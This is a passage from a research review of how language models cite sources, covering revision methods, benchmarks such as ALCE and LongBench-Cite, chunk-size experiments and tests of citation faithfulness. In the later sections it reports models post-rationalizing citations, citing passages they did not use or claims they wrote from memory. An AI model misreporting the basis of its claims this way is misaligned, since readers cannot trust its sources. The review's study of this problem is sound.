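On average, the agents broke 31% of the covered points after content feedback and 21% after format feedback, although a request for bullet points or a summary gives no reason to drop any content. When revising, Perplexity's agent often left out citations altogether, and 68% of its reports had none after it was told to reflect. OpenAI's agent kept fewer citations and made fewer supported claims.

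Further rounds of feedback could undo earlier corrections. After the first revision, Perplexity's agent had made 90% of the requested additions. Two revisions later, only 66% of all the additions requested by then were still in place.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on 75 of the questions. The first turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, and the second gave the revision to a separate language model with access to search. After content feedback, the separate model reduced the break rate for OpenAI's reports from 29.6% to 10.7%. However, the share of cited claims with support fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 without the remedy. A revision can therefore preserve a report's content but leave claims with citations that don't support them, so a system should check the citations again after every revision.

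Newer models outperform the ones in this study, and the effect of using a stronger model is uncertain. In a small 10-question trial, OpenAI's larger o3 model still broke 19.1% of the covered points after content feedback. A language model did the scoring, although two of the researchers agreed with at least 95% of its verdicts in a sample of 60.

### Repairing only the faulty sentences

One way to limit such damage is to let the editor change only a few specified passages. *RINI* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this to correct research proposals, written by language models, that claim to introduce a method someone else has already published. This error differs from ordinary lack of support because a proposal can describe the method accurately and cite the right paper, but still present the method as new.

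The model often failed to credit the earlier paper correctly, even with that paper in the prompt. Across 175 proposals written this way, the model identified the paper as relevant in 137 but credited it correctly in only 61. In 71 proposals, the model claimed that something else was new, and in 37 of these the same paper already covered that too.

RINI first finds the sentences that claim the contribution and links them to passages in the earlier paper. It keeps the surrounding text, because "we use this method" and "we introduce this method" mean different things. Next, it checks whether anything else the proposal presents as new is also in that paper. A second call to the model then suggests up to four replacements, each for an exact stretch of text. A simple program checks that each stretch occurs exactly once in the proposal and that the edits stay within set limits. If either check fails,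 RINI keeps the original proposal.

One proposal introduced a search method called "Token-Level Max-Sum" that was actually the existing method ColBERT. RINI changed the sentence to credit ColBERT and turned claims about the method's advantages into questions for the planned experiments to test. It left the rest of the research plan unchanged.

To test RINI, Du and colleagues revised 360 proposals in three ways, and five annotators judged the results without knowing which method had produced them. Self-revision received no additional evidence, while direct revision and RINI both received the earlier paper and were told that it established the contribution. A repair was successful if it fixed the problem, added no new error about the contribution and kept the useful research content. The first column covers the 240 proposals that needed correction according to all three evaluations, and the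 others cover all 360.

| Method | Successful repairs | Proposals with new errors | Technical method preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | 11.7% | 16 | 359 of 360 |
| Direct revision | 39.1% | 29 | 344 of 360 |
| RINI | **72.2%** | 0 | 358 of 360 |

RINI and direct revision had the same paper, so better evidence can't explain RINI's 33-point lead. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the audit from that of the limited edits. Because the researchers supplied the decisive paper, it also doesn't test the search, which caused many of PURR's failures. Only one annotator judged each revision in the main test.

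### Correction in commercial products

Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety includes a tool that compares a model's answer with documents supplied by the developer and flags unsupported content. With its correction function, the tool also returns a revised text. *Correction capability helps revise ungrounded content and hallucinations* (katelynrothney, 2024), a post on a Microsoft blog, announced a preview of this function in September 2024.

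In an example from Microsoft's documentation, an answer gives the latest version of a product as SuperWidget v2.1, while the source has v2.2. The function changes only the version number. According to the documentation, the tool officially supports only English and limits the length of the text.

Microsoft stresses that its correction tool doesn't guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*. If a company has released v2.3 of its product but the source document still lists an older version, the tool could replace a correct answer with the outdated number. Developers would also need to measure how often the tool misses errors or changes correct sentences in answers based on their own documents.

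### Rewriting, hedging or deleting

Rewriting works best when the evidence contains the right information. If an answer dates Marta Lind's comet to 4 May 1931 and a reliable source gives 14 May, the editor only has to change the day. If the source gives only the month, the editor can remove the day and keep the rest. Huang similarly argues that when an answer's only error is one unsupported detail, a small revision keeps more of the useful content than starting again.

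If no source gives a date, replacing the one in the statement is risky because the editor may take a date from a different event, as PURR did with the caesarean section. Mulakkayala and colleagues note that every rewrite is another chance for the model to make a mistake. It is better to search again, remove the date or say that the sources don't give one.

Hedging is useful when the evidence is weak or the sources disagree, but the reader would still want to know about the claim. The hedge should make clear what is uncertain. "Sources differ on whether she found it on 4 or 14 May" is better than "She may have found it on 4 May", because it explains the doubt and the reader can check it. Deleting an unsupported drug dose is safer than hedging it, because someone might act on the number despite the warning.

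A system should sometimes discard the whole answer instead of revising it. If a user asks why Lind won a prize that she never received, correcting the details of the answer will not help, and the system should explain that she did not win it. When only part of an answer lacks support, Huang recommends withholding that part and giving the rest.

Deleting unsupported claims makes a system look better than it is if the score is only the share of claims with support. If eight of an answer's ten claims have support, deleting or correcting the other two raises the score from 80% to 100%, but correcting them leaves ten supported claims instead of eight. An evaluation should therefore also report how many supported claims remain.

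The choice also depends on how reliable the support checker is. Many checkers reject claims that their sources support, and automatic deletion would remove these claims without the reader knowing. If the system instead marks rejected claims as unverified, the reader can still look them up.

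## Citing while writing, and how long the cited passage should be

RARR and most of its successors search for sources after the text is written. With inline citation, the model cites sources as it writes, and the designer has to decide how long each citable passage should be. A reader can check a single sentence quickly, but without the surrounding paragraph it may give the claim little support.

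### Numbered passages and markers

In the simplest set-up, a search finds a few passages, and a program puts them in the prompt, each with a number and a title. The prompt also includes an instruction to answer from these passages and to end each sentence with the bracketed numbers of the passages that support it. If passage 1 describes Marta Lind's discovery of a comet in 1931 and passage 2 lists the orbit she published in 1932, a sentence about both events should end with the numbers 1 and 2. The model generates these numbers the same way as any other text, so it can write a wrong number or leave one out.

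*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, by Gao and colleagues, introduced ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), the benchmark that set this pattern. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous questions that need several short answers. QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films Gong Li acted in, and ELI5 consists of "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum. The system searches 21 million Wikipedia passages for ASQA and QAMPARI, and 899 million web passages for ELI5. Each passage has 100 words, and a sentence can cite up to three passages.

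ALCE scores citation recall and precision, and separately scores the answer's fluency and correctness. Citation scores alone would be easy to exploit, because a system could copy the best-matching passage word for word and cite it. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, ALCE is one of two benchmarks that more than one study used, and nine studies reused it.

Gao and colleagues tried several ways of giving ChatGPT the passages, and the table shows the results on ASQA, in percent. Correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

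| What ChatGPT received or did | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| Summaries of ten passages | 43.3 | 68.9 | 61.8 |
| Extracts from ten passages | 41.4 | 65.3 | 57.4 |
| New searches while writing | 32.4 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| Five full passages, best of four answers | 40.2 | 84.8 | 81.6 |

Giving the model five full passages worked about as well as more elaborate methods. Summaries and extracts let it draw on more passages and slightly improved its answers, but they left out details and made its citations worse. Searching while writing worked poorly, apparently because it is hard to write a detailed query before reading any passages.

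The last row comes from generating four answers and keeping the one with the highest automatic citation recall. Part of the gain arises because the same score was used to select the answers and to report the result. Selection raised the automatic score from 75.3% to 83.9%, but when people judged a sample of the answers, recall rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%.

Results also varied a lot by question type. With five full passages, recall was 51.1% on ELI5 and 20.5% on QAMPARI. The models are long out of date, but many later systems use the same format and tests.

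### Training a model to correct its citations

ALCE tests prompting and supplies no training data. *FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a cited answer, label each of its citations and then write a corrected answer. The labels distinguish mismatches, where the passage doesn't support the sentence, from irrelevant citations, where the passage supports the sentence but has nothing to do with the user's question. A system trained only to avoid mismatches can get a perfect citation score for well-sourced sentences that are irrelevant to the question.

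To create the training labels, the researchers used a support checker to find mismatches and a relevance model to find irrelevant citations. GPT-4o wrote the first corrections, and the researchers kept only those that improved both the citations and the answer. They then used reinforcement learning, with rewards for labelling citations correctly and for improving on the first attempt.

On ASQA, prompting a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave a citation F1 (the harmonic mean of citation recall and precision) of 55.6. FineRef raised this to 84.9 and correctness from 40.2% to 43.1%. FineRef's self-correction probably accounts for only a small part of the gain, because CaLF, an earlier method that trains a model on its own best-cited answers, had already reached 81.5 and 41.7%. *C²-Cite* (2026) also uses training, to connect each citation marker more closely with the content it refers to.

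### Choosing the evidence before writing

*Attribute First, then Generate* has the model choose its evidence before it writes anything:

1. The model copies out the stretches of text, called spans, that it needs from the source documents. Many are shorter than a sentence.
2. It groups the spans so that each group can become one sentence, and puts the groups in order.
3. It writes one sentence from each group, with the earlier sentences in view so that the text reads smoothly.

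Each sentence then cites the spans in the group it was written from. For a summary of Marta Lind's career, the model might group "found a comet in May 1931" from one document with "published its orbit in 1932" from another, and write one sentence from the pair. In the version with the best results, the model groups the spans and writes the sentences in a single step.

Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues compared this version with ALCE-style prompting, which cited whole documents, using Google's Gemini for both. Annotators judged whether the cited text fully supported each sentence, and the researchers timed how long this took.

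| Task | What the model cites | Cited text per sentence | Sentences with full support | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Whole documents | 844 tokens | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| Summaries | Selected spans | 75 tokens | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Answers to questions | Whole documents | 2,153 tokens | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Answers to questions | Selected spans | 48 tokens | 94.4% | 35 seconds |

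Shorter citations cut the annotators' time by about half on summaries and about 40% on answers. They also improved support for answers but reduced it for summaries. Of 109 sentences the annotators marked as unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the cited span or in the one next to it. Extending every span to a full sentence raised the automatic support score. Some spans were evidently too short, though a reader who opened the document at the right place would have found the missing details.

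The method calls the model several times, so it is slower than writing an answer in a single call. The timing comparison also covers only spans and whole documents, so it doesn't show whether a span is quicker to check than a paragraph. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses 1,500 examples to train two small models to cite the least text that is enough to support an answer.

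### Training a model to cite sentences

*LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trained models to cite sentences in documents of up to 128,000 tokens. A program numbers every sentence in the document. After each statement, the model writes one sentence number or a range, such as 6–8, and so sets the length of the cited passage.

The researchers created the training data with GLM-4, a language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI:

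1. GLM-4 reads a long document and writes a question and an answer.
2. The system uses each sentence of the answer to retrieve chunks of 128 tokens, and GLM-4 adds citations to these chunks.
3. GLM-4 picks out the supporting sentences from each cited chunk and the chunks on either side, and gives them as ranges.
4. The system discards any answer in which fewer than 20% of the statements have a citation.

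This produced 44,600 examples for training models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Using ranges improved the citations. When the researchers built the data by retrieving single sentences instead, the citations pointed to scattered numbers, and the 9-billion-parameter model's citation F1 on one test set was 50.1 instead of 63.6.

Their benchmark, LongBench-Cite, has 1,000 questions in English and Chinese. GPT-4o scores recall as 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited text supports the statement fully, partly or not at all. For precision, each cited snippet counts as correct if it supports at least part of the statement, and a range of sentences counts as one snippet. The benchmark also reports the average snippet length, since a model could otherwise score well by citing the whole document.

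GPT-4o had a citation F1 of 65.6 with snippets averaging 220 tokens, or about six sentences. The 8-billion-parameter LongCite model reached 72.0 with snippets of 85 tokens. GPT-4o's correctness fell from 78.2 to 69.4 out of 100 when it had to cite. Training a model to cite avoided this drop. LongCite scored 71.7 for correctness, compared with 67.6 for the same base model trained on the same answers without their citations.

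Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, improved the LongCite model without any new labels. Their method scores a citation by how much the cited sentences affect the probability that the model would write the statement:

reward = log *p*(statement | only the cited sentences) − log *p*(statement | the document without them)

If the statement is 50 times more probable given only the cited sentences than given the rest of the document, the reward is log 50, or about 3.9. Leaving a necessary sentence out of the citation lowers the reward in two ways. It makes the statement less probable given the cited text, and more probable given the rest of the document, which still contains some of the evidence.

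For each statement, the system samples ten possible citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. This raised citation F1 on LongBench-Cite from 73.8 to 77.5. Training the model to prefer the selected citations and then sampling again raised it to 79.1. At first, the model learned to cite more text instead of better text, because the selected citations were slightly longer than the originals. On one dataset, its F1 fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Padding the rejected citations with random nearby sentences until both versions were equally long raised F1 there to 71.5.

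*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes ReClaim, a system that trains one model to write a claim and another to select the evidence for it from the document.

LongCite also includes a direct comparison of citable units, all with GLM-4 as the model. The table gives citation F1.

| How the model adds citations | 128-token chunks | Numbered sentences |
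|---|---|---|
| While writing, from the full document | 51.6 | 65.4 |
| While writing, from retrieved text | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Afterwards, from the full document | 47.3 | 57.3 |
| Afterwards, from retrieved text | 63.8 | 62.8 |

Sentences did better in three of the four comparisons, but this is weaker evidence for short citations than it appears. In the first row, the snippets made of numbered sentences averaged 169 tokens, which is longer than the chunks. The chunks also had a fixed length and often cut sentences in half. In the second row, the snippets were short, at 48 tokens, but the model had only isolated sentences and its answers were less correct than those based on chunks.

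### An experiment on passage size

In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the citable unit's size by giving four models the same documents divided into citable units of different sizes. They hypothesized that a sentence often can't support a claim without its neighbours. In their example, one sentence names Alberic III, and the two sentences after it give the family relationship needed to answer the question. The model answered correctly but cited only the sentence with his name. When the three sentences formed a single chunk, the model cited that chunk, which supported the whole answer.

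The researchers used 585 English questions from LongBench-Cite and cut the documents into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B (8B means 8 billion parameters). Each model always received the complete document, so only the numbering of the text changed.

Larger chunks have an obvious advantage. A model that cites two chunks of eight sentences has cited 16 sentences, while a model that cites two single sentences has cited two. The longer text is more likely to contain the evidence, even if its size has no other benefit. Wang and colleagues therefore define citation volume as

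*V* = number of cited chunks × sentences per chunk

and compare chunk sizes only among statements with a similar volume, such as 8 to 15 cited sentences. The matching was close. In the range from 16 to 31 sentences, Llama 70B cited 19.1 sentences on average with two-sentence chunks and 18.2 with eight-sentence chunks. The models wrote 60,976 statements in total, and 47,297 of them fell within the ranges the researchers compared.

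A language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, judged the citations by these rules:

- **Precision** is the share of cited chunks that contain some information relevant to the statement.
- **Recall** is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether all the cited chunks, read together, support the statement fully, partly or not at all.
- **Citation F1** combines the two for each statement. The researchers average it within each of the four datasets and then give the datasets equal weight.

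The researchers labelled 200 statements themselves, and the judge's F1 matched theirs exactly 81% of the time. Agreement was similar for small and large chunks.

### Four to eight sentences did best

Each cell of the table gives the F1 with the smallest chunks available, then the highest F1 at any chunk size, with that size in sentences in brackets. The lower rows leave out very small chunks because models seldom cite dozens of separate sentences for one statement.

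| Sentences cited | Smallest chunk | Llama 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 | 0.461 → 0.564 (4) | 0.563 → 0.725 (4) | 0.507 → 0.687 (4) | 0.508 → 0.751 (4) |
| 8–15 | 1 | 0.375 → 0.625 (4) | 0.451 → 0.686 (8) | 0.372 → 0.667 (8) | 0.497 → 0.756 (8) |
| 16–31 | 2 | 0.536 → 0.548 (8) | 0.551 → 0.738 (16) | 0.398 → 0.677 (4) | 0.393 → 0.773 (8) |
| 32–63 | 4 | 0.448 → 0.636 (16) | 0.612 → 0.849 (8) | 0.495 → 0.688 (32) | 0.718 → 0.751 (16) |

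The best chunk size was four or eight sentences in 12 of the 16 settings, and it was never the smallest. F1 was 2% to 97% higher at the best size than at the smallest, with a median gain of 40%. Wang and colleagues describe this as the loss from sentence-level citation, but the smallest chunk was a single sentence in only eight settings, where the median gain was about 50%.

The correctness of the answers hardly changed overall. Moving from single sentences to the passage size with the best citations changed correctness by between −2.3% and +4.4% across all statements, depending on the model. Losses were larger within some volume ranges. For statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, correctness was 14% to 22% lower for three of the models. The researchers give the figures for individual ranges less weight because correctness applies to a whole answer, whose statements can fall into several ranges.

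Small chunks seemed to hurt large models more. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the best chunk size improved F1 by 2% for Llama 8B, 70% for Llama 70B and 97% for GPT-OSS 120B. GPT-OSS 120B ranked last of the four models with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks, so a benchmark with a fixed chunk size can favour one model over another.

The contrast in gains is partly due to one small dataset, LongBench-Chat. It supplies about 35 of the 585 questions but counts for a quarter of the average, and Llama 8B scored unusually high on it with two-sentence chunks. Without that dataset, the gains would be about 25% for Llama 8B, 52% for Llama 70B and 68% for GPT-OSS 120B. Larger models would still gain more, but the smallest would no longer appear almost unaffected by chunk size.

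### The best size depends on the task

The next table gives Llama 70B's citation F1 for statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, with the best score for each dataset in bold.

| Dataset | Task | 2 sentences | 4 sentences | 8 sentences | 16 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Combining facts from several documents | 0.315 | **0.602** | 0.565 | 0.459 |
| LongBench-Chat | Varied questions from users | 0.129 | **0.485** | 0.482 | 0.443 |
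| GovReport | Summarising government reports | 0.653 | 0.826 | 0.879 | **0.901** |
| MultiFieldQA | Factual questions on one document | 0.494 | 0.795 | 0.775 | **0.821** |

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to where the evidence is. A summary of a government report draws on long continuous passages, which large chunks keep together. A HotpotQA answer depends on facts in different places, so a large chunk mostly adds irrelevant text. When Llama 70B cited only four to seven sentences on HotpotQA, single sentences scored slightly higher than four-sentence chunks (0.524 compared with 0.516).

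A system could therefore set one chunk size per task. To test this, the researchers picked the best size for each dataset using half of the questions and applied it to the other half, repeating this with five random splits. Citation F1 was 16% to 30% higher than with single sentences, depending on the model. On average, this improvement was 73% of the gain from choosing the best size for each dataset with hindsight.

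This test is useful because, unlike the main comparison, it uses separate questions to choose the size and to measure the gain. But it requires knowing the type of task. It also doesn't keep the amount of cited text equal, and its only baseline is single sentences. A fixed size for every task, such as eight sentences, might do nearly as well.

### Does the scoring favour large chunks?

The precision rule is more lenient for large chunks, because one relevant sentence is enough to make the whole chunk count. Suppose a statement depends on three sentences in a paragraph of eight, and the model cites the entire paragraph. If each sentence is a separate chunk, precision is 3/8 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.55. If the paragraph is one chunk, precision and F1 are both 1, although the model has cited the same text.

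LongBench-Cite's original rule counts a range of eight sentences as one snippet, which would avoid this difference. Wang and colleagues count every chunk in the range separately, which makes their test much harsher on single sentences.

The researchers reply that leniency can't explain the whole pattern. Recall depends only on the combined text, so the way that text is divided can't inflate the score. If larger chunks were better only because of the precision rule, recall should not fall as chunks grow, but it peaked below the largest available size in 15 of the 16 settings. They suggest that large chunks contain so much irrelevant text that the model misses evidence it would otherwise have found.

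This is good evidence that chunks can be too large, but it does little to show that single sentences are too small. Recall was highest with the smallest available chunks in seven of the 16 settings, and with one- or two-sentence chunks in nine. Most of the improvement in F1 therefore came from precision, the measure in dispute. For GPT-OSS 120B with 16 to 31 cited sentences, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks.

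Wang and colleagues also draw a conclusion from the low precision. Models could have scored well by citing only the most relevant sentence, but they kept citing its neighbours too. This suggests that they can find the right part of a document but not the exact sentences. That is a weakness for a system that highlights single sentences, although the cited text may still support the claim.

Some of the low scores may also come from the judge, which reads each cited chunk without the text around it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o scored LongCite's citations lower than people did, because the snippets often contained words such as "he" or "our method", which are unclear without the previous sentence.

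### What matching by volume leaves out

Matching the amount of cited text doesn't ensure that the statements are comparable. When the model cites eight-sentence chunks, even a simple fact that depends on one sentence comes with at least eight sentences of cited text. When it cites single sentences, a statement reaches that volume only if the model cites eight of them, perhaps because the statement is complicated or the evidence is hard to locate. The comparison may therefore be between easy statements and difficult ones. In the range from 8 to 15 sentences, Llama 70B wrote 1,077 statements with eight-sentence chunks but only 339 with single sentences. Wang and colleagues answer that they measure the quality of citations, not their frequency, but this doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty.

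The matched comparison also has to exclude statements that cite exactly one sentence, because no larger chunk can have a volume of one. Sentence-level citation should work best for those statements.

Finally, at the largest possible chunk size in each range, a statement can have only one citation. For example, a statement with a volume of 8 to 15 can cite only one eight-sentence chunk. The largest possible size was the best in nine of the 16 settings, so F1 peaked and then fell in only seven. The count of 12 is therefore weaker evidence for an ideal size of four to eight sentences than it appears.

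The experiment had no search step, since the models always had the full document. In a system that retrieves its evidence, chunk size also affects which passages the model sees, and the best size for retrieval may differ from the best size for citation. The models also wrote the answer and the citations together, so a different chunk size could change what they claimed as well as what they cited. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) separates these effects in its test of an add-on that attaches citations to finished answers, keeping the answers fixed and changing only the model that chose the citations.

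### Short enough to check, long enough to support the claim

The benchmarks that Wang and colleagues criticise as too fine-grained allow models to cite passages longer than one sentence. ALCE's 100-word passages contain roughly four or five sentences. LongBench-Cite numbers single sentences but lets the model cite a range, and the snippets that LongCite and SelfCite select average two or three sentences.

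The main reason to keep citations short is that people can check them faster, but Wang and colleagues did not measure this. They argue that the benefit disappears when a model cites many sentences at once. With single-sentence chunks and a volume of 8 to 15, the models cited about nine separate sentences per statement, and only 30% to 39% of these were relevant. A reader would have to look up all nine to find the few relevant ones.

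While labelling their 200 statements, the researchers felt that very short and very long chunks were both inconvenient. With chunks of one or two sentences, they often had to read beyond the citation to judge the claim. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

A product can use different units for the two purposes. It could give the support checker a paragraph and show the reader that paragraph with the most relevant sentence highlighted. If the highlight leaves out a needed detail, the reader can probably still see it in the rest of the paragraph.

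## Whether the model used the passage it cites

Citation scores based on support don't show whether the model relied on the passage it cites, so researchers have developed other tests.

### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document and that document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A post-rationalized citation fails the last condition and may also fail the second. If a model writes from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then looks for any page containing the word "Berlin", it may cite one about the city's nightlife, which doesn't support the statement.

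Nobody can observe causal influence directly, so Wallat and colleagues list two conditions that a faithful citation should meet, although an unfaithful one can also meet both. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should either write something different or get its answer from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should too.

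Post-hoc attribution can't meet the causal condition because the search comes after the writing. The search may return a document that was already in the model's input, but that doesn't establish whether the document affected the answer. Revision systems are a partial exception. When RARR changed a report's date from 2016 to 2015, the passage it had found caused the change of year, but not the rest of the sentence.

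### Whether this matters to someone checking a claim

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that caused it. Someone who only wants to check a drug dose needs the corroborative kind, and a contributive citation could be less useful to them. If the model misread a page, that page caused the statement but doesn't support it. If the model wrote the dose from memory, Wallat and colleagues think it should cite nothing or name itself as the source, which would leave the reader without a page to check.

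A model that already has an answer may pick evidence to match it. Suppose it learned an old drug dose in training, and one of five retrieved pages still gives that dose while the other four give a new one. A citation to the outdated page would pass a support check, and a reader who opened only that page would not learn that the other four disagree.

Knowing what the model used can also help with checking whether its claim is correct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues took a model's answers to 1,000 questions from each of two datasets and found the sentences in the text that had most influenced each answer. They then asked the same model whether those sentences supported the answer. Its verdicts predicted which answers were correct much better when it was given only those sentences than when it was given the whole text. The experiment didn't include sentences chosen in another way, so some of the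 gain may come from giving the model less to read.

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant changes to the documents can change which document a model cites. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They took questions from Natural Questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each.

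1. The model answers the question and cites its sources.
2. The researchers take a cited statement from the answer, usually just a few words such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of another passage.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites that passage for the same statement.

| Passage that received the words | Cases built | Cited the altered passage |
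|---|---|---|
| Random passage | 1,344 | 12% |
| Relevant passage that the answer had not cited | 702 | 57% |
| Passage that the answer had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The percentages cover only the cases in which the model repeated the original statement (63% to 70% of cases). For random passages, the figure is 12% (116 of 936).

A few stray words contain almost no information, so a model that chose its citations by content would have little reason to cite them. But the words may mean more in a relevant passage. If a passage about the largest penguins ends with "Emperor penguin", a person might also take those words as the answer.

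### Why 57% is not the share of unfaithful citations

Wallat and colleagues report in their abstract that "up to 57% of the citations" lack faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the number as a share of the citations in current systems. The experiment instead measured how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered to attract a citation, and 57% was the highest of three results.

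A model could take every answer from the right passage but choose its citations by matching words. With unaltered documents, all its citations might point to the passages it used, but it would still often cite a planted passage if there were one. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one statement, so it may sometimes have cited the altered passage as well as the original.

A low score wouldn't prove that citations are faithful either, because a model could write every answer from memory, cite the page that agrees best and ignore the planted words. Wallat and colleagues' result is good evidence that word matching influences the citations of Command R+, but it doesn't show what share of ordinary citations are unfaithful. They tested one model on one dataset and call their analysis limited.

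### A controlled reproduction

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and added a control. Their prompt required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original citation. They planted the sentence's longest four-word sequence, measured in characters.

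In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

The control measures how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words:

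attributable rate = *P*(cites the passage | words planted) − *P*(cites the passage | no words planted)

The table gives this rate, counting only citations attached to the sentence that the words came from.

| Dataset | Relevant, uncited passage | Random passage | Passage cited for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% | 13.0% |
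| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% | 10.6% |

For relevant, uncited passages, the control rate is zero by design, because removing the four words restores the original input and the model, which ran without randomness, then gives its original answer. For random passages, the researchers had to measure this rate, because they had also swapped in a passage from another question. Across all the models they tested, 17 of 7,625 control runs cited the swapped-in passage.

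The control matters most for passages that the answer had already cited for something else. The researchers chose these passages because the answer cited them, so the control rate is 100% if a citation anywhere in the answer counts. With the planted words, the model cited the passage in 79% to 90% of cases, which would look like severe post-rationalization without the control. On Natural Questions, it cited the passage in 58 of 69 cases with the planted words and in all 69 without them, an attributable rate of −15.9 points. This selection effect disappears if only citations for the planted sentence count, as in the table, though only RAGTruth has enough questions for a reliable estimate in that column. The effect probably doesn't explain Wallat and colleagues' 55%, since they also looked for citations of the same statement.

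Khan and Bhuyan also stopped excluding answers in which the planted words didn't reappear. The same four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers when nothing was planted, because the model tended to repeat itself.

The rates are far below 57%, but the two studies used different models, prompts and citation formats, so the difference can't be attributed to the control. For relevant, uncited passages, the control changed nothing. Khan and Bhuyan describe their result on Wikipedia questions as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. This has the same problem as the 57%, because it measures the share of citations that moved when they planted words. They acknowledge that the model may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the planted words. They haven't checked by hand how often this explains the result.

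### Rewarding correct answers doesn't help

Khan and Bhuyan then asked whether training a model to find correct answers also makes its citations more faithful. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and rewards a match. Three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, were trained this way, starting from the same Qwen model. The table shows how often the agents cited a relevant, previously uncited passage after words were planted in it.

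| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was clearly better than the original model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3.0 points worse. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, because the reward doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it may have missed a smaller improvement.

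The researchers also gave the agents fixed passages, although the agents had been trained to search for their own. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model. An agent that runs its own searches might cite differently. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words.

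### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues tested whether changing the evidence changes a model's answer. They replaced a number, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. If the model repeats the original number, that number must have come from memory. In one question, they changed the date of the Seljuk Empire's founding to 1866, but the model still wrote 1037 and cited two of the altered passages. In another, they changed the release date of the first iPhone to 1967, and the model copied the false date.

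They estimated that the models wrote 1.2% to 15.7% of citable claims from memory. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 13.3% for the largest, with 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. The four largest models added citations to 89% to 100% of the claims they wrote from memory, about as often as to other claims.

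The rate also depends on how implausible the false date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 4.6% for shifts of 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. A model that does not copy an absurd date is arguably behaving well, so Abbas and colleagues consider the smallest change the fairest test. In an earlier version, they left the passage titles unedited, so a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Mistakes like this roughly doubled some of the rates.

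This test comes closer to measuring use than the planting test does, but it only shows which source the model follows when its memory and the passages disagree. Normally they agree, and either could have produced the answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the tested values without any passages, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. That doesn't prove it took those 191 values from the passages before they were altered.

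Abbas and colleagues also conclude that checking support can't reveal claims written from memory, because the model will cite a passage that agrees with them. This holds when such a passage exists. But in their experiment, no passage still contained the remembered value, so a good support checker should have rejected the claims written from memory. The small NLI models they used didn't, and also gave low scores to claims whose cited passage did contain the value. The result may therefore reflect weak checkers more than a limit on checking support.

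### Looking inside the model

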